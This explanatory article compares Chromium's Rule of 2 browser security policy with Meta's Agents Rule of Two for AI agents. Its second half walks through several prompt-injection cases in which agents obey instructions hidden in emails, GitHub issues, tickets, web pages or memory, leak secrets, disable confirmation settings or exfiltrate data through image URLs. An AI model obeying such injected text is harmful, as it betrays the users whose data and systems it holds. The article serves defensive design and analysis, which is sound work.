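# Chromium's Rule of 2 and Meta's Agents Rule of Two

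## What is Chromium's Rule of 2, and why does it work?

The Rule of 2 is a security rule for the code of Chromium, the open-source browser project on which Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Opera are built. Chromium's developers have documented the rule since 2019, and it allows a piece of code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. In October 2025, Meta adapted the idea for AI agents. Under its Agents Rule of Two, an unsupervised agent may combine at most two of the following in one session: untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. This limit applies until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

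An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, such as sending email, browsing or running code. A session is one run of an agent with one context window, which is the text the model can see. Each new session starts with a fresh context window. Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads as data. For example, someone asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one of them, from a stranger, tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The model receives both the owner's request and the stranger's message as text, so it may follow the stranger's instructions and forward the inbox.

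Browser engineers faced a related problem long before AI agents existed. Browsers routinely open files from untrusted sources, and occasionally one of those files is designed to take over the program that opens it.

### How a file takes over a program

A running program keeps its data in memory, which is like a long row of numbered cells. A pointer is a number that records where in the row a piece of data is. In C and C++, the languages of most older browser code, the programmer is largely responsible for making sure that every pointer leads to the right place and that nothing runs past the end of the space set aside for it.

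Programmers get this wrong in a few common ways. Suppose an image file is labeled as 100 pixels wide but contains 200. Careless code reserves room for 100, copies in all 200, and overwrites whatever was stored in the next cells. This is a buffer overflow. In a use-after-free error, the program frees a block of memory, stores something else there, and later follows an old pointer as if the original data were still in place. Google (2021) described all such errors as pointer mistakes that cause the program to misinterpret memory. They usually cause a crash, but an attacker who chooses the file's bytes can partly control what gets written to the wrong cells, and a skilled attacker can use that to make the program run their own instructions.

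A memory-safe language prevents such reads and writes through some checks at compile time and others while the code runs. Given the oversized image, the program then reports an error or stops cleanly.

The worst case needs several things to go wrong at once. An attacker puts a crafted image on a web page, and the browser fetches it. C++ code decodes the image, overruns its memory, and starts running the attacker's instructions. If the decoder has all the user's rights, the attacker now has them too, and the user has done nothing except visit a page. Chromium's page *The Rule Of 2* says that bugs in this kind of code typically rate as Critical or High, the top grades on the project's severity scale.

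The rule allows two of the conditions but not all three because removing any one of them stops the attack or limits its damage. If the input can come only from a source the attacker can't impersonate, the attacker can't deliver the crafted image. If the decoder is memory-safe, the overrun can't corrupt memory. And if the decoder runs with few privileges, the attacker gains control of a process that can do very little.

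Chromium's developers supported the rule with figures that are now dated. They cited a 2019 estimate by Matt Miller of Microsoft that memory-safety issues made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed through security updates each year. In Chromium's own bug tracker, as of March 2019, all but about 5 of 130 public Critical bugs were obviously memory corruption. A separate Chromium analysis of 912 High or Critical bugs since 2015 found that around 70% were memory-safety bugs, and half of those were use-after-free. The samples differ, so the comparison is weak evidence, but the argument for the rule would lead us to expect a higher share among Critical bugs, because corrupting memory is the usual way to take full control of a privileged process.

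Recent releases show much the same pattern. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for September lists 230 security fixes, and all five Critical bugs are memory errors. Arghire (2026), in *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*, counted 163 memory-corruption and 125 use-after-free flaws in Chrome 156 in October. One exception is a Critical bug in Chrome 152, which Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for August describes as a failure to validate input in the Chromecast code. These numbers show where the danger lies, but they don't measure how many attacks the rule has prevented.

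### The three conditions

Chromium considers an input untrustworthy if it has a non-trivial grammar, comes from an untrustworthy source, or both. A grammar here is the set of rules, written or unwritten, for how a format arranges its bytes. Any machine on the internet counts as an untrustworthy source until there is evidence otherwise.

The developers apply the definition loosely. Read literally, it would cover nearly everything, including a complicated file from Google's own servers. If a format were simple enough that a programmer could easily write a safe parser for it, they would not much care where the data came from, at least as far as memory safety goes. They also accept complex formats if the data verifiably comes from the browser's maker and nobody can have altered it on the way. So the inputs that cause trouble in practice are both complex and of doubtful origin, as most of the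 web is.

Chromium classifies an implementation language as unsafe if it lacks memory safety, "including at least C, C++, and assembly language". Go, Rust, Python, Java, JavaScript, Kotlin and Swift are safe. The classification depends on the language of the underlying code, even if a programmer calls it from another language. For example, Android offers a Java class for decoding images, but the class relies on a C++ graphics library, so Chromium does not accept it as memory-safe.

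High privilege is relative. Components such as the computer's firmware and the operating system's kernel have the most. A process (a running program that the operating system keeps apart from others) has the next most if it runs under a person's user account, because it can do anything that person can do, with all of their data. Chrome consists of many processes. The browser process, which coordinates the rest, and the process that drives the graphics chip are both at this level. Renderer processes, which turn a web page's code into what appears on screen, have low privilege when they run in a sandbox and the browser keeps pages from different sites in separate renderers.

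### Removing a condition

The most thorough way to satisfy the rule is to write the code in a memory-safe language. Before Chromium had a JSON parser written in Rust, its Android version used a small Java program to check incoming JSON, a common text format for structured data, before passing it to the C++ parser. The Rust parser made that step unnecessary, and the developers consider it safe for untrusted data even when it runs with high privilege.

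When code has to stay in C++, developers can lower its privilege by sandboxing it. Chromium describes sandboxing as separating code that handles untrustworthy data from the rest and restricting what that code can do. The mechanisms differ by operating system. For example, to inspect a downloaded ZIP archive, a developer starts a helper process with few rights, gives it the archive, and gets back a well-formed answer in a message. The browser process must still check that answer, because an attacker may by then control the helper.

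That check can fail, which can let an attacker inside the sandbox trick a more powerful process into doing what the attacker can't do directly. With the help of AI models, the Chrome security team found a flaw that would have let an attacker in control of a renderer trick the browser process into reading files on the user's computer. The flaw had been in the code for more than 13 years, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

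The remaining remedy is cryptographic proof that the data comes from a business the developers have reason to trust, which for Chrome might be a company in Google's own group. Chromium gets this proof from its own update channels, or from an encrypted connection to a server whose keys are already built into the browser. Large content can travel by an insecure route if its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the content, arrives by a trusted one and the browser checks that the two match. This works for components and settings that Google ships. It doesn't help with the open web, and Malwarebytes' *Google to support the use of Rust in Chromium* (2023) is surely right that a browser can almost never eliminate untrustworthy input. For most browser code, developers therefore have to choose between changing the language and reducing the privilege.

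### Normalization: the PNG example

A privileged process sometimes needs the contents of a complex file from an untrusted source. Chromium's developers handle this through normalization, which converts the file to a much simpler form before any privileged process handles it. Their example is PNG, an image format whose standard C decoder has a history of memory-corruption bugs.

The PNG first goes to a low-privilege process, which decodes it into a bitmap containing the raw pixels, the image's dimensions and a little information on how to interpret the pixels. The low-privilege process sends this bitmap in a message to the high-privilege process, which reads it with a simple parser. If the bitmap is valid, the high-privilege process uses it, perhaps after compressing it again to save space. An invalid bitmap only causes the parse to fail.

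Now suppose the PNG was malicious and the attacker has taken over the decoder. The attacker can send any bytes to the high-privilege process, but that process never parses the PNG. It accepts only pixels, a size and a few labels, and a parser for those is short enough that a programmer has a fair chance of getting it right. Unless that parser or the messaging code has a bug, the attacker can do no more than produce a wrong picture.

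Chromium's messaging system is written in C++ for speed, and the developers openly accept the risk of memory bugs in it. They argue that the risky area is now much smaller and well suited to fuzzing, a form of testing that feeds a program large amounts of malformed data. They also warn that data can be safe to parse while its meaning remains untrustworthy. For example, a well-formed file path can still lead out of the folder where it is supposed to stay. Normalization protects the memory of the program that reads the path, but it doesn't determine whether the file should be opened.

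Chrome Security reported in autumn 2025 that Chrome 139 had moved PNG parsing to a memory-safe implementation. Bawa (2026) added in *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* that the shipping browser no longer included the old C library. According to Antipov (2026), in *C++ отправляют на заслуженный отдых*, an article on a Russian security news site, a Rust decoder for BMP images was in use by July 2026, ICO and JPEG were in preparation, and WebP was to come later.

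### The rule as policy

The Chrome Security Team generally refuses to approve a change or new feature that meets all three conditions. The developers list the exceptions they have allowed.

The Chromium team trusts Protobuf, Google's format for packing structured data into messages, at high privilege even when the sender may be hostile, though it would rather developers used Chromium's own message system. This exception covers only the container, so if the message carries a complex file, the rule still applies in full to that file. The team also trusts RE2, a library that searches text for patterns, because its grammar is limited and its testers have for years assumed that both the patterns and the text might come from an attacker. In both cases all three conditions still hold, but the team judges this particular C++ code safe enough to allow, so the rule in practice is a little less strict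 than its one-line version.

The developers admit that some older parts of Chromium break the rule, and their first priority is to avoid adding more. Their example is the networking process on Windows, which is written in C++, handles a lot of untrustworthy data, and does not run in a sandbox by default. Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*, a table last revised for Chrome 128, also lists the networking process as unsandboxed on Android and Linux.

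The Windows violation, which Chromium's developers chose as their example, was still unresolved in the spring of 2026, seven years after the date of the figures in the rule's documentation. Engineers turned the network sandbox on by default in late 2025, in preparation for a full launch, but reverted the change on 8 December. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) still described the work as experimentation.

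### What the rule costs

Sandboxes use a lot of memory and computing time, because the smallest thing Chromium can isolate is a process. The problem is worst on Android, where running more processes causes the system to shut down other apps and background tabs far more often. In an essay on memory safety, Chromium's developers call the network service part of "the doom zone", since it is a large body of C++ that parses complex data "from any maniac on the network". They could in principle give every website its own network process, which would make a takeover much less serious but would multiply the number of processes.

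In the same essay, the team that enforces the Rule of 2 admits that insisting on it keeps Chrome developers from shipping features, because starting a new process to handle untrustworthy data sometimes takes too many resources. They don't say which features or how many. They concluded that more and stronger sandboxes would not be enough, and argued that stopping the bugs at the source would take fewer resources.

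Chromium's developers are interested in Rust because it offers memory safety at close to the speed of C++. With Rust on every platform, they write, a privileged process can handle untrustworthy data directly, without the overhead and complexity of a separate helper process. This makes it practical to build features that would have been left out because running C++ in a sandbox required too many resources.

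Chromium now uses Rust more widely than the wording of the rule suggests. In January 2023 Google allowed only third-party Rust libraries, and the rule still lists Rust as approved "for third-party use". But under the project's current guide for Chromium developers, anyone may choose Rust without special approval. By April 2026 the security team had also begun moving a component of the privileged browser process from C++ to Rust. This component controls what each renderer may access, and the team was running a live experiment with the change in Canary, Chrome's earliest test version.

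The switch need not make the browser slower. The new BMP decoder took about six months to build and cut average decoding time by 20 to 50%, depending on the platform, though Antipov reports that the developers credit simpler modern libraries and the removal of obsolete code rather than Rust itself. AI may also reduce the work of rewriting. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how Google's security team used an automated process to replace C code in giflib, an image library, with Rust. Performance did not suffer, but the translation needed continuing human oversight.

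AI has also made the alternative, finding and fixing bugs in the old code one at a time, look more plausible. *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the Chrome team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. Google still sees rewriting high-risk components in Rust as the long-term answer. Fixing so many bugs is good for users, but it also suggests that many had gone undiscovered in code that experts had searched for years.

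Rust also has a gap, because programmers can mark code as `unsafe` and do things there that the compiler would otherwise forbid. Much of Rust's standard library depends on such code. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) describes several memory-safety bugs that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found in the library with an AI scanning system. A program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them. Bae still thinks Rust's safety model is worth keeping, and the finding gives no reason to prefer C++. But it does mean that even a memory-safe language can depend on code that people have to check by hand.

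Chromium's written rule allows for this. Sections of unsafe code must be as small as possible, sit behind a safe interface and come with written reasons why they are correct, and an expert must review them carefully. The project's introductory guide to Rust is less strict. It encourages developers to avoid `unsafe` where they can, and otherwise leaves the decision to them.

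## What does Meta's Agents Rule of Two require, and how does it extend the lethal trifecta?

Chromium's developers can rewrite a dangerous decoder in Rust, but people building AI agents had no comparable remedy in 2025 because nobody knew how to make a language model reliably ignore instructions hidden in the text it reads. They could only limit what an agent reads and what it can do afterwards, as Meta's rule does. The rule grew out of a warning by Simon Willison, the founder of the Datasette software project, who named prompt injection in September 2022.

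### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 16 June 2025) lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into finding the private data and sending it out (exfiltration).

Willison had first used the phrase a few weeks earlier, on 26 May, about an attack on users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, he describes how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner posted an issue, a public note for reporting bugs, in a public project. They complained that the project's author deserved more recognition and asked for a new chapter about the author on the project's front page, listing everything else the author was working on.

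The owner only had to ask Claude, Anthropic's model, to look at the issues. Claude was connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models tools. It read the owner's private projects and described them in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could see. One project contained plans for a move to South America, according to Willison's (2025) *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*. The agent already had permission to do all of this, so nobody had to steal a password.

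The attack works because the model receives the owner's request and the stranger's note as one sequence of text and can't reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from the stranger's. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that paste visitors' text into database commands. A visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats the trifecta as a structural weakness that better-worded prompts can't fully fix.

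Vendors sell filters that try to catch malicious text before the model acts on it. Willison distrusts these filters because vendors typically promise to stop something like 95% of attacks, and an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and real attackers can also learn from their failures.

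*The Economist* suggested in September 2025 that AI developers should work like Victorian engineers, who couldn't trust their iron and so built in spare strength. Willison mostly agreed with the comparison but thought it was wrong for security. In a reply included in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026), he argued that if an attack has a 1% chance of getting through, an adversary will find it.

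Removing a capability protects data regardless of how the model responds to an attack. If an agent can't send data out, an attacker who controls it completely still can't receive the data. If it has no private data, there is nothing to steal, and if it never reads a stranger's text, the stranger can't give it instructions. That is why Willison says the only reliable way to prevent this kind of theft is to remove one of the three capabilities.

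He usually recommends removing external communication, because this tends to leave the agent most useful. But data can leave in unexpected ways. For example, an agent can put stolen text into the web address of an image, which sends the text to the attacker's server when the image loads. Microsoft 365 Copilot blocked images from unapproved sites, but its approved list included a Microsoft site with a page that forwarded requests to any address. A researcher could use that page to get the data out.

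### Meta's rule

On 11 August, Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, linked to the Rule of 2 after Alex Russell pointed out its similarity to the lethal trifecta. Willison's own essay on the trifecta was almost two months old by then, so he seems to have arrived at the three-part pattern without borrowing it from Chromium. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, combines the two ideas and names both as its inspiration.

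Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

To change state is to alter something outside the conversation, such as a file, a database record or a hotel booking.

The limit applies "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Robustness research is work on making models behave properly under attack. Meta doesn't give a test or success rate that would count as reliable, so it is unclear exactly when the rule would lapse. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

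If a task needs all three properties within a single session, Meta says the agent must not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through another reliable way to validate them.

Meta counts properties per session because an injected instruction can affect the model only while it is in the context window. A new session starts without the instruction, unless someone copies it over or the agent saved it and reads it again. A developer who splits a task across sessions therefore has to check what passes between them.

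Meta says the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the security risks. If a developer removes the tool for sending email, no wording of an attack can make the agent use it. A filter only makes the attack less likely to succeed.

### Email-Bot

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches old mail for context and sends replies. An attacker sends the bot's owner a spam message that contains instructions for the bot. Email-Bot opens the message to summarise it, which is [A], whether or not the owner ever opens it. It follows the instructions and gathers the private contents of the inbox, which is [B]. Then it uses its tool for sending new email to forward everything to the attacker, which is [C].

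Meta describes three ways to stop this. In the [BC] version, Email-Bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. The bot can still search the inbox and send replies without asking its owner. But it can't help with mail from strangers, such as a new customer or a recruiter, and sorting that mail is much of the reason to want an assistant.

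It can also be hard to know who wrote a piece of text. In August 2025 Willison discussed an attack that Zenity Labs, a security company, had demonstrated on Cursor, a coding tool. Many companies automatically turn support emails into tickets in Jira, their internal task tracker, so a stranger could create a ticket by sending an email. A programmer's agent that read the ticket would sometimes follow the instructions in it and leak a secret key. Cursor's makers advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content. Willison thought this would be difficult because attackers have so many ways to get text to a model.

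In the [AC] version, Email-Bot reads untrustworthy messages and acts freely but has no access to sensitive data or systems. Meta's example is a bot running in a test environment. An injection may still take control of the bot, but the bot can't reach anything worth stealing or damaging. Without access to the real inbox, the bot can do little for its owner, so this version mainly suits people who are developing or testing it.

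In the [AB] version, Email-Bot reads all the mail but can send new messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The spam can still make it write the attacker's email, but the email doesn't go out unless the owner approves it. The bot can still summarize and search the mail, which is what makes it useful. However, someone has to spend time reading the drafts carefully enough to notice when one contains private emails from the inbox.

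For a personal assistant, [AB] looks like the best of the three configurations. It also fits Willison's advice to start by restricting how data can leave the system.

### Three more designs

Meta also outlines a travel assistant, a web research assistant and an internal coding agent, each restricting a different property. Meta specifies the controls, and most of the drawbacks below follow from them.

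| Design | Property restricted | Controls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant [AB]: searches the web and uses private information to make bookings | [C] | A person confirms every action, such as a reservation or deposit. The agent visits only web addresses that trusted sources return, and none that it constructs itself. | The user has to approve each step, and the agent can't reach some useful pages. |
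| Web research assistant [AC]: fills in forms and sends many requests to arbitrary websites | [B] | The browser runs in a restrictive sandbox without the user's saved logins. The agent gets little private information beyond the initial request, and the user learns how their data might be shared. | The agent can't use the user's accounts or tailor its research to their files. |
| Internal coder [BC]: writes and runs code on a company's own infrastructure | [A] | A filter checks who wrote each piece of data before the agent reads it. People review harmless data that the filter has blocked by mistake. | The agent can't freely read outside material, and staff have to maintain the filter and review its errors. |

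A developer can restrict a property without removing it. The travel assistant still books hotels and spends money, but Meta counts it as [AB] because a person confirms each of those actions and the agent can't construct web addresses to carry data out. To find out whether an agent follows the rule, a developer therefore has to do more than count its tools. They also have to judge whether the controls on the third property would stop an attacker. The approved list in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how such a control can fail.

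The internal coder's developers want it to work at scale with few human interruptions, so they keep its access to production systems, the ones the company runs on, and restrict what it reads. But programming often requires outside information. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical security agent that must look up a newly published flaw on the internet, then check whether the company's AI training system uses the affected software. The agent has to read public web pages. It may also have access to the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and could send them out over its internet connection.

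The paper proposes restricting internet access for agents that handle the weights, and suggests enforcing such limits through permissions. In an example company, an agent that may read the database can't also send email outside the company or make web requests. If other parts of the system assign it both kinds of permission, the software removes the external one. This policy is stricter than the trifecta requires because it treats all input as untrustworthy, so the company doesn't have to trace where every piece of text came from.

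### What Meta widened

Meta's first property, [A], is almost the same as Willison's untrusted content, which is any text or image under an attacker's control that could reach the model. Meta's other two properties are broader than his.

[B] extends the trifecta's private data condition to include sensitive systems. Meta's diagram, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *Prompt injection*, includes users' private data, company secrets, source code and production settings. An attacker may strongly want to change a payment server's settings even with no interest in reading them.

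[C] covers changing state as well as communicating externally. The two overlap, because an agent can leak data by writing it somewhere the attacker can read it. The GitHub agent leaked data this way through its pull request. In July 2025 Willison described a similar attack on users of Supabase, a database service, in which a malicious support ticket could make a programmer's agent copy secret keys into the ticket. He pointed out that Supabase's read-only mode would remove the agent's means of communication, which was writing to the database.

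Meta's wider wording also covers changes that do harm even if the attacker never learns anything. For example, an agent might read customers' complaints and be able to cancel orders in a shop's database, but not be able to send anything out. It doesn't have the lethal trifecta, but a customer could still write a complaint telling it to cancel everybody's orders. Under Meta's rule this agent has [A], [B] and [C], so it needs supervision. The same goes for an assistant that reads spam and can delete the owner's mail, or one that reads web pages and can buy things with the owner's saved card.

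Every agent with the lethal trifecta also has Meta's three properties, so the rule covers all the cases Willison warned about and others. Its exception for human approval resembles Willison's earlier advice, from June 2025, that an agent connected to the software company Atlassian's tools should at least get a person's confirmation before posting replies an attacker could see.

Willison acknowledged in an August talk that the trifecta doesn't cover agents whose tools could do damage without leaking data, which he called "a whole other set of problems". In the same talk he praised the principle behind the paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. That principle already covered deletions and purchases. Meta mostly combined data theft and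 damage into one short rule that developers can remember.

The comparison with Chromium is less exact because one of Chromium's three conditions, an unsafe implementation language, has no counterpart among Meta's properties. An agent built on a model that can't reliably refuse injected instructions always has a similar weakness. If we count the model as the unsafe language, Chromium's logic would let an agent have untrustworthy inputs or high privilege, but not both. Meta divides privilege into [B] and [C] and lets an agent that reads untrustworthy inputs keep one of them, so in this respect its rule is more permissive than the Chromium rule that inspired it.

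Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, wrote on 2 November that he liked the rule "a lot". He had spent years looking for clear ways to explain prompt injection to developers, and the trifecta had worked best. He thought its one problem was that it covered only data theft, and he wrote that adding changes of state "neatly solves this". He was also pleased that another major lab had concluded that prompt injection was unsolved and that developers couldn't depend on filters. He called the rule the best practical advice so far for building secure agents, though he soon objected to Meta's treatment of one of the permitted pairs.

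His approval carries some weight because he had followed these attacks for three years and collected dozens of them. But he was judging whether the rule is sensible and easy to explain. Meta's post describes only hypothetical agents and includes no measurements of how often attacks succeed against agents that follow the rule.

### The limits Meta stated

Meta lists several dangers that the rule doesn't address, including agents' mistakes, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), spam and the help that agents can give attackers. For example, an internal coding agent that reads only trusted data can still misunderstand a request and delete the wrong database.

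Less serious effects of prompt injection also remain, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. For example, the [AB] version of Email-Bot might read a malicious message and report that a supplier has a new bank account. The bot itself sends and changes nothing, but the attacker succeeds if its owner believes the summary and pays the wrong account. Meta classes misleading answers as a lower-consequence outcome, but the harm depends on how people use them.

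Meta also describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. A coding agent could satisfy the rule as [BC] and still have access to every production system in the company. Least privilege would limit the agent to the systems its work requires, so a mistake or a successful attack could do less damage.

Even a design that follows the rule can fail, for example if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta therefore recommends several layers of protection, including its own Prompt Guard, which tries to identify prompt injections, and LlamaFirewall, which coordinates protections. Willison distrusts filters like Prompt Guard as a main defence, but Meta recommends it in addition to the Rule of Two, whose limit should hold even when the filter misses something.

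Some of the agents people most want will be hard to fit into the rule. Meta gives the example of a background process, where asking for human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta prefers ordinary software restrictions and human approval for now, but it is researching whether oversight agents, AI systems that check other agents' actions, could eventually give that approval.

It also suggests building the rule into MCP. Tools could declare which of the three properties they involve, and the system could then allow an action, refuse it or ask for approval. This would help with Willison's main complaint about MCP, that it encourages people to combine tools from different sources and leaves them to notice dangerous combinations. Someone who adds a calendar tool to an email assistant is unlikely to check whether the two together have all three properties.

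## Is an agent with only two of the three properties safe?

The diagram in Meta's post shows the three properties as overlapping circles, with "danger" where all three meet. The original version labelled the areas where only two overlap "safe". Willison had praised the rule, but he soon updated his article to point out that an agent that reads untrustworthy inputs and can change state (the combination [AC]) can do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He noted that making an exception for [AC] would undermine the simplicity of the rule.

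An agent with no access to passwords or private files can still do harm if it can read web pages and fill in forms. For example, a malicious page could make it book every table in a restaurant under false names. The restaurant would lose an evening's business even though no private data leaked.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes access to any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. He said an agent without [B] may write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" for its user's security. His examples were an agent in a tight sandbox and one that can't reach production systems. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". One of the post's authors described the rule as a minimum bar, not a sufficient level of security.

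### Which systems matter?

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection to the rule. On this reading, an agent that can cancel orders in a shop's live database has [B] even if it can't read customers' names, so [AC] covers only agents whose actions can't do serious damage. But somebody has to decide which systems are sensitive before counting an agent's properties, and the rule gives little help with that. The reasoning can also become circular, because after any accident with an [AC] agent, people can say the system was sensitive all along.

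Ayzenberg speaks of security outcomes for the agent's user, which leaves out harm to others, such as the restaurant. Meta's [AC] example, a research assistant that fills in forms and sends many requests to arbitrary websites, could cause similar trouble for other people while its user loses nothing.

Even when only the user's interests count, "sensitive" is hard to define in a way a computer can enforce. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, points out that the word's meaning depends on context and that formal policy languages can't express it. Someone has to spell out which data are sensitive and which sites are trusted, and the answer can change as the agent's task develops.

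An ordinary-looking file can also turn out to be sensitive. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Its agent asked the programmer before running commands, but it could edit project files without asking, including one with a setting that turned off all confirmations. Text hidden in the project's code could therefore make the agent change the setting and run a command on the programmer's computer. A developer listing the sensitive systems on that computer could easily have missed the settings file. In later versions of the editor, the agent has to ask before changing that file.

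### How far the browser comparison goes

Comparing Meta's three pairs with Chromium's one by one, which Meta doesn't do, shows where Meta's rule takes more risk. With Ayzenberg's clarification, an [AC] agent is much like one of Chrome's sandboxed renderers. It handles hostile input and an attacker may take it over, but it has access to little. Chromium's rule would allow that, and it would also allow [BC], where the agent receives no hostile input.

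Meta permits an [AB] agent, which reads strangers' messages while it has access to the owner's private mail, but Chromium's logic would rule it out. The equivalent in a browser would be a C++ image decoder that can read all the user's files, with outgoing traffic blocked to keep it from sending them out. Chromium's developers would want to rewrite the decoder in a safer language or take away its access to the files. Agent builders have no equivalent of a safer language yet, so they would have to take away the agent's access to the mail.

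Meta allows this pair because it describes an attack as a path from [A] through [B] to [C], in which hostile text arrives, the agent reaches something valuable, and the agent then sends it out or damages it. Blocking any step stops the attack, and an attacker gains little from an agent that reads private mail but can't send or change anything. But in an [AB] agent, the block on [C] has to hold every time, even though the attacker may already control the model. Chromium would reject [AB], though it is the most useful pair under Meta's rule because it suits personal assistants best.

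### Changing properties during a session

Meta says an agent can sometimes move safely from one pair to another without starting again. It gives the example of an agent that browses the internet as [AC] and then makes a one-way switch to [B], with communication disabled while it uses internal systems. It leaves out the details, but the order of events is what makes this work. Suppose an analyst wants to compare competitors' public prices with the company's own costs:

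1. The agent starts with web access and no internal data. It reads the competitors' pages, and from then on the developer has to assume that the model may be following somebody else's instructions.
2. Software outside the model switches off every tool that can send data or change anything.
3. Only then does the agent open the company's cost files. It now has [A] and [B] but not [C].
4. It shows the comparison to the analyst.

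This agent has all three properties over the course of the session, so a literal reading of the rule would forbid it. Meta allows it because the agent loses the ability to communicate externally before it gains access to sensitive data. Meta's example mentions only communication, but [C] also covers changes of state, so the agent must lose its write access too, or a competitor's page could make it alter the cost files.

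Suppose the analyst then asks the agent to email the comparison to a colleague. If the software switches email back on, the context window will still contain the competitors' pages, along with the company's costs. An injection in those pages that had no effect for an hour could still cause the model to send out the costs once email is available. Starting a fresh session from the comparison doesn't solve this by itself, because the model wrote the comparison after reading the hostile pages and may have included injected instructions in it. The simplest solution is for the analyst to read the comparison and send it personally.

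Switching off communication completely is also harder than it sounds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its developers required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but mistakenly let one routine network command run without approval. An attacker could use that command to steal secret keys from a programmer's machine.

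### Files and memory that carry the attack forward

A new session protects the user only if no text from the attacker carries over into it. In 2024 a security researcher showed that a malicious document or web page could plant an instruction in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app loaded this memory into the fresh context window of each later conversation, so it kept sending the user's messages to the attacker.

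In the discussion of Willison's article, one commenter objected that Meta had left out taint tracking, which means labelling data from an untrustworthy source and passing the label on to everything derived from it. If an agent reads a stranger's email and then writes a note, the note is tainted, and a later session that opens the note has [A]. The objection is sound because the rule counts properties per session.

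This is difficult to do for a language model because, when it reads text from several sources, nobody can yet tell which of them shaped a particular sentence of its answer. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. Everything then carries every label after a few steps, so the labels no longer help in deciding what to allow.

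Another approach, used in *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), is to divide the work between two agents and limit the text that passes between them. One agent reads the untrustworthy material but can't take privileged actions. The other takes those actions but never sees the material, and receives only short hints about what to do next, each checked by a filter. The reading agent can see what the other has done so far, so it only has to supply what is missing. In tests on software repairs and office-style tool use, the pair completed most of what an ordinary agent could while preventing the injection attacks.

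This resembles how Chromium turns a suspicious image into plain pixels before a privileged process handles it. But a short hint is still text, and a model may follow it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their design depends on short injections rarely working against the strongest models. Their design is therefore good for lowering the odds of an attack, whereas removing a tool prevents its use entirely.

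### Defences checked by proof

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), Brijesh Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, examines several of these mechanisms mathematically. He compares two agents that carry out the same plan. A monitor, which is ordinary software, allows or refuses each of their tool calls. In the first agent, the model may obey injected text, and the attacker chooses which text it obeys and when. The second agent, the reference, reads untrustworthy text but never obeys it. The first agent counts as secure if it leaks only what an attacker could also get from the reference.

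The comparison is useful because many agents disclose information on purpose. A calendar assistant might send its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an injection makes it send the calendar, the attacker learns only what a meeting request would have revealed. If the injection also gets a password reset code, the code is a leak because the reference would never send one.

Dongol's other paper applies the same idea to actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. The agent fails the test if an injection makes it pay twice, because the reference pays only once. But it passes if an injection changes the payee, because the attacker could have written a different name on the invoice instead. An agent that passes can still pay a criminal, because the test shows only that obeying injected text added nothing to what the attacker could already do.

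Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the results for the following defences.

| Defence | Leaks | Unwanted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke every tool an injection could use at the first untrustworthy read | Prevented | Prevented |
| Restore those tools only in a fresh session | Prevented | Prevented |
| Have the user approve the exact call | Prevented, apart from a timing clue | Prevented |
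| Revoke the tools after the untrustworthy read | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Restore the tools while the old text is still in context | Not prevented | Not prevented |
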